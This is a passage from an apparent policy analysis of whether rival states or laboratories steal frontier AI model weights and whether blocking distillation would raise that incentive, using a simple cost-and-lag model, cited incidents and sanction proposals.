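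### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Going by the numbers in the table, a state should already have stolen the weights of a released model, but none is publicly known to have done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have emerged since. RAND's earlier report counts at least one leading model that leaked permanently, but a leak isn't necessarily a break-in. In 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone put them online.

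The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that states don't want weights. A thief would keep quiet, and the developer might not notice or might have reasons not to announce it. If someone thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen frontier weights, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, the lack of a known theft should lower the first estimate only to about 15%.

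Good security may explain the lack of thefts, but reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the level that stops criminal gangs, a lower level than stopping leading state hackers would require. Distillation and open-weight models may instead have made theft less attractive, or states may be saving their effort for better models. Public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Theft of other AI assets has continued alongside distillation. Following the earlier thefts of OpenAI's internal messages and Google's chip files, hackers this year auctioned data they took from Mercor, which may be worth billions of dollars according to *AISN 71*, CAIS's AI safety newsletter. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that posed as two insiders, one from Anthropic and one formerly at the White House, to get the login details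 of people who study AI policy. Those logins would give the group information about policy, but not a model.

In March, Anthropic also accidentally published 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026).

Distillation has not replaced espionage in general. In the documented cases, thieves took either things that a model's answers can't supply, such as chip designs and research secrets, or training data, which serves much the same purpose as answers bought from a model.

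### Whether blocking distillation would encourage theft

If distillation reduces a rival's reason to steal weights, blocking distillation should strengthen that reason. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this in public. The nearest argument is about securing weights, not blocking distillation. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that better security might make countries race harder to build advanced AI, because winning would be worth less if a rival could easily steal the winner's weights. The post presents this as a possible side effect, not as a reason to leave weights unguarded.

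ASIS International reports that a US House committee treated deceptive distillation and trade-secret theft as parts of one pattern, which it took as proof that American deterrence isn't working. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, gives the title of the committee's report as "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Taken literally, the title implies that the less China can buy, the more it will steal, but the committee was not making a point about weights.

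The model shows when the side effect would occur. Let $N$ be the rival's lag without distillation. Blocking distillation turns a distiller into a thief of released models only if

$$D < \frac{C}{v} < N$$

The company selling cheap models would break even on stealing only at a lag of 50 months, so no plausible block on distillation would make it steal. The state breaks even at three months and already has reason to steal, even while it can distil. A block might change the decision only for the laboratory short of chips, which lags by six months and breaks even at 8.3 months. If blocking added three months to its lag, stealing a released model would be worth $270 million to it, against a cost of $250 million. Nobody knows how many months distillation saves, or therefore whether a real company is in this position.

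A laboratory would probably try easier substitutes before stealing weights. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. A laboratory could also buy other people's conversations or pay experts. If it did steal, training data like Mercor's would replace the model answers it had lost more directly than weights would, and it could use the data with its existing chips.

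In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Xu argues that cutting off distillation would hurt China's big technology companies less than its independent laboratories. The independents would therefore have the strongest new motive to steal weights, but they are less able than a state to break into a well-guarded network and would probably need a state's help or a bribed employee.

Sanctions on distillers may be riskier than technical barriers. Sen and colleagues find that when a company can detect distillation, a large enough finite penalty always deters it completely. But the newcomer in their model can only distil or stay out of the market, while a real rival might steal the weights instead.

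Suppose $200 million of the laboratory's $250 million cost of theft is foreign business it expects to lose. If the United States has already taken that business away as punishment for distilling, theft costs only $50 million more, and a six-month lag makes it worthwhile. CNAS proposes a gradual approach that partly avoids this problem. The government would first sanction the resellers and bar American companies from serving the Chinese developers, and would block the developers' assets only if they kept distilling. Until then, the developers would still have something to lose by stealing.

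There is still good reason to act against distillation, because the side effect requires a particular combination of costs and lags, while distillation harms American developers more directly. The side effect is a reason to strengthen the protection of weights at the same time, since raising $C$ offsets a rise in $N$.

The same reasoning supports Toner's warning against a narrow focus on distillation, and her preference for measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing threat intelligence. If a block on distillation raised the laboratory's lag from six months to seven, theft would gain it $210 million, still less than the $250 million cost. If staff also moved from guarding weights to catching distillers, and this cut the cost of theft to $200 million, theft would become profitable, though neither the longer lag nor the lower cost would be enough by itself.
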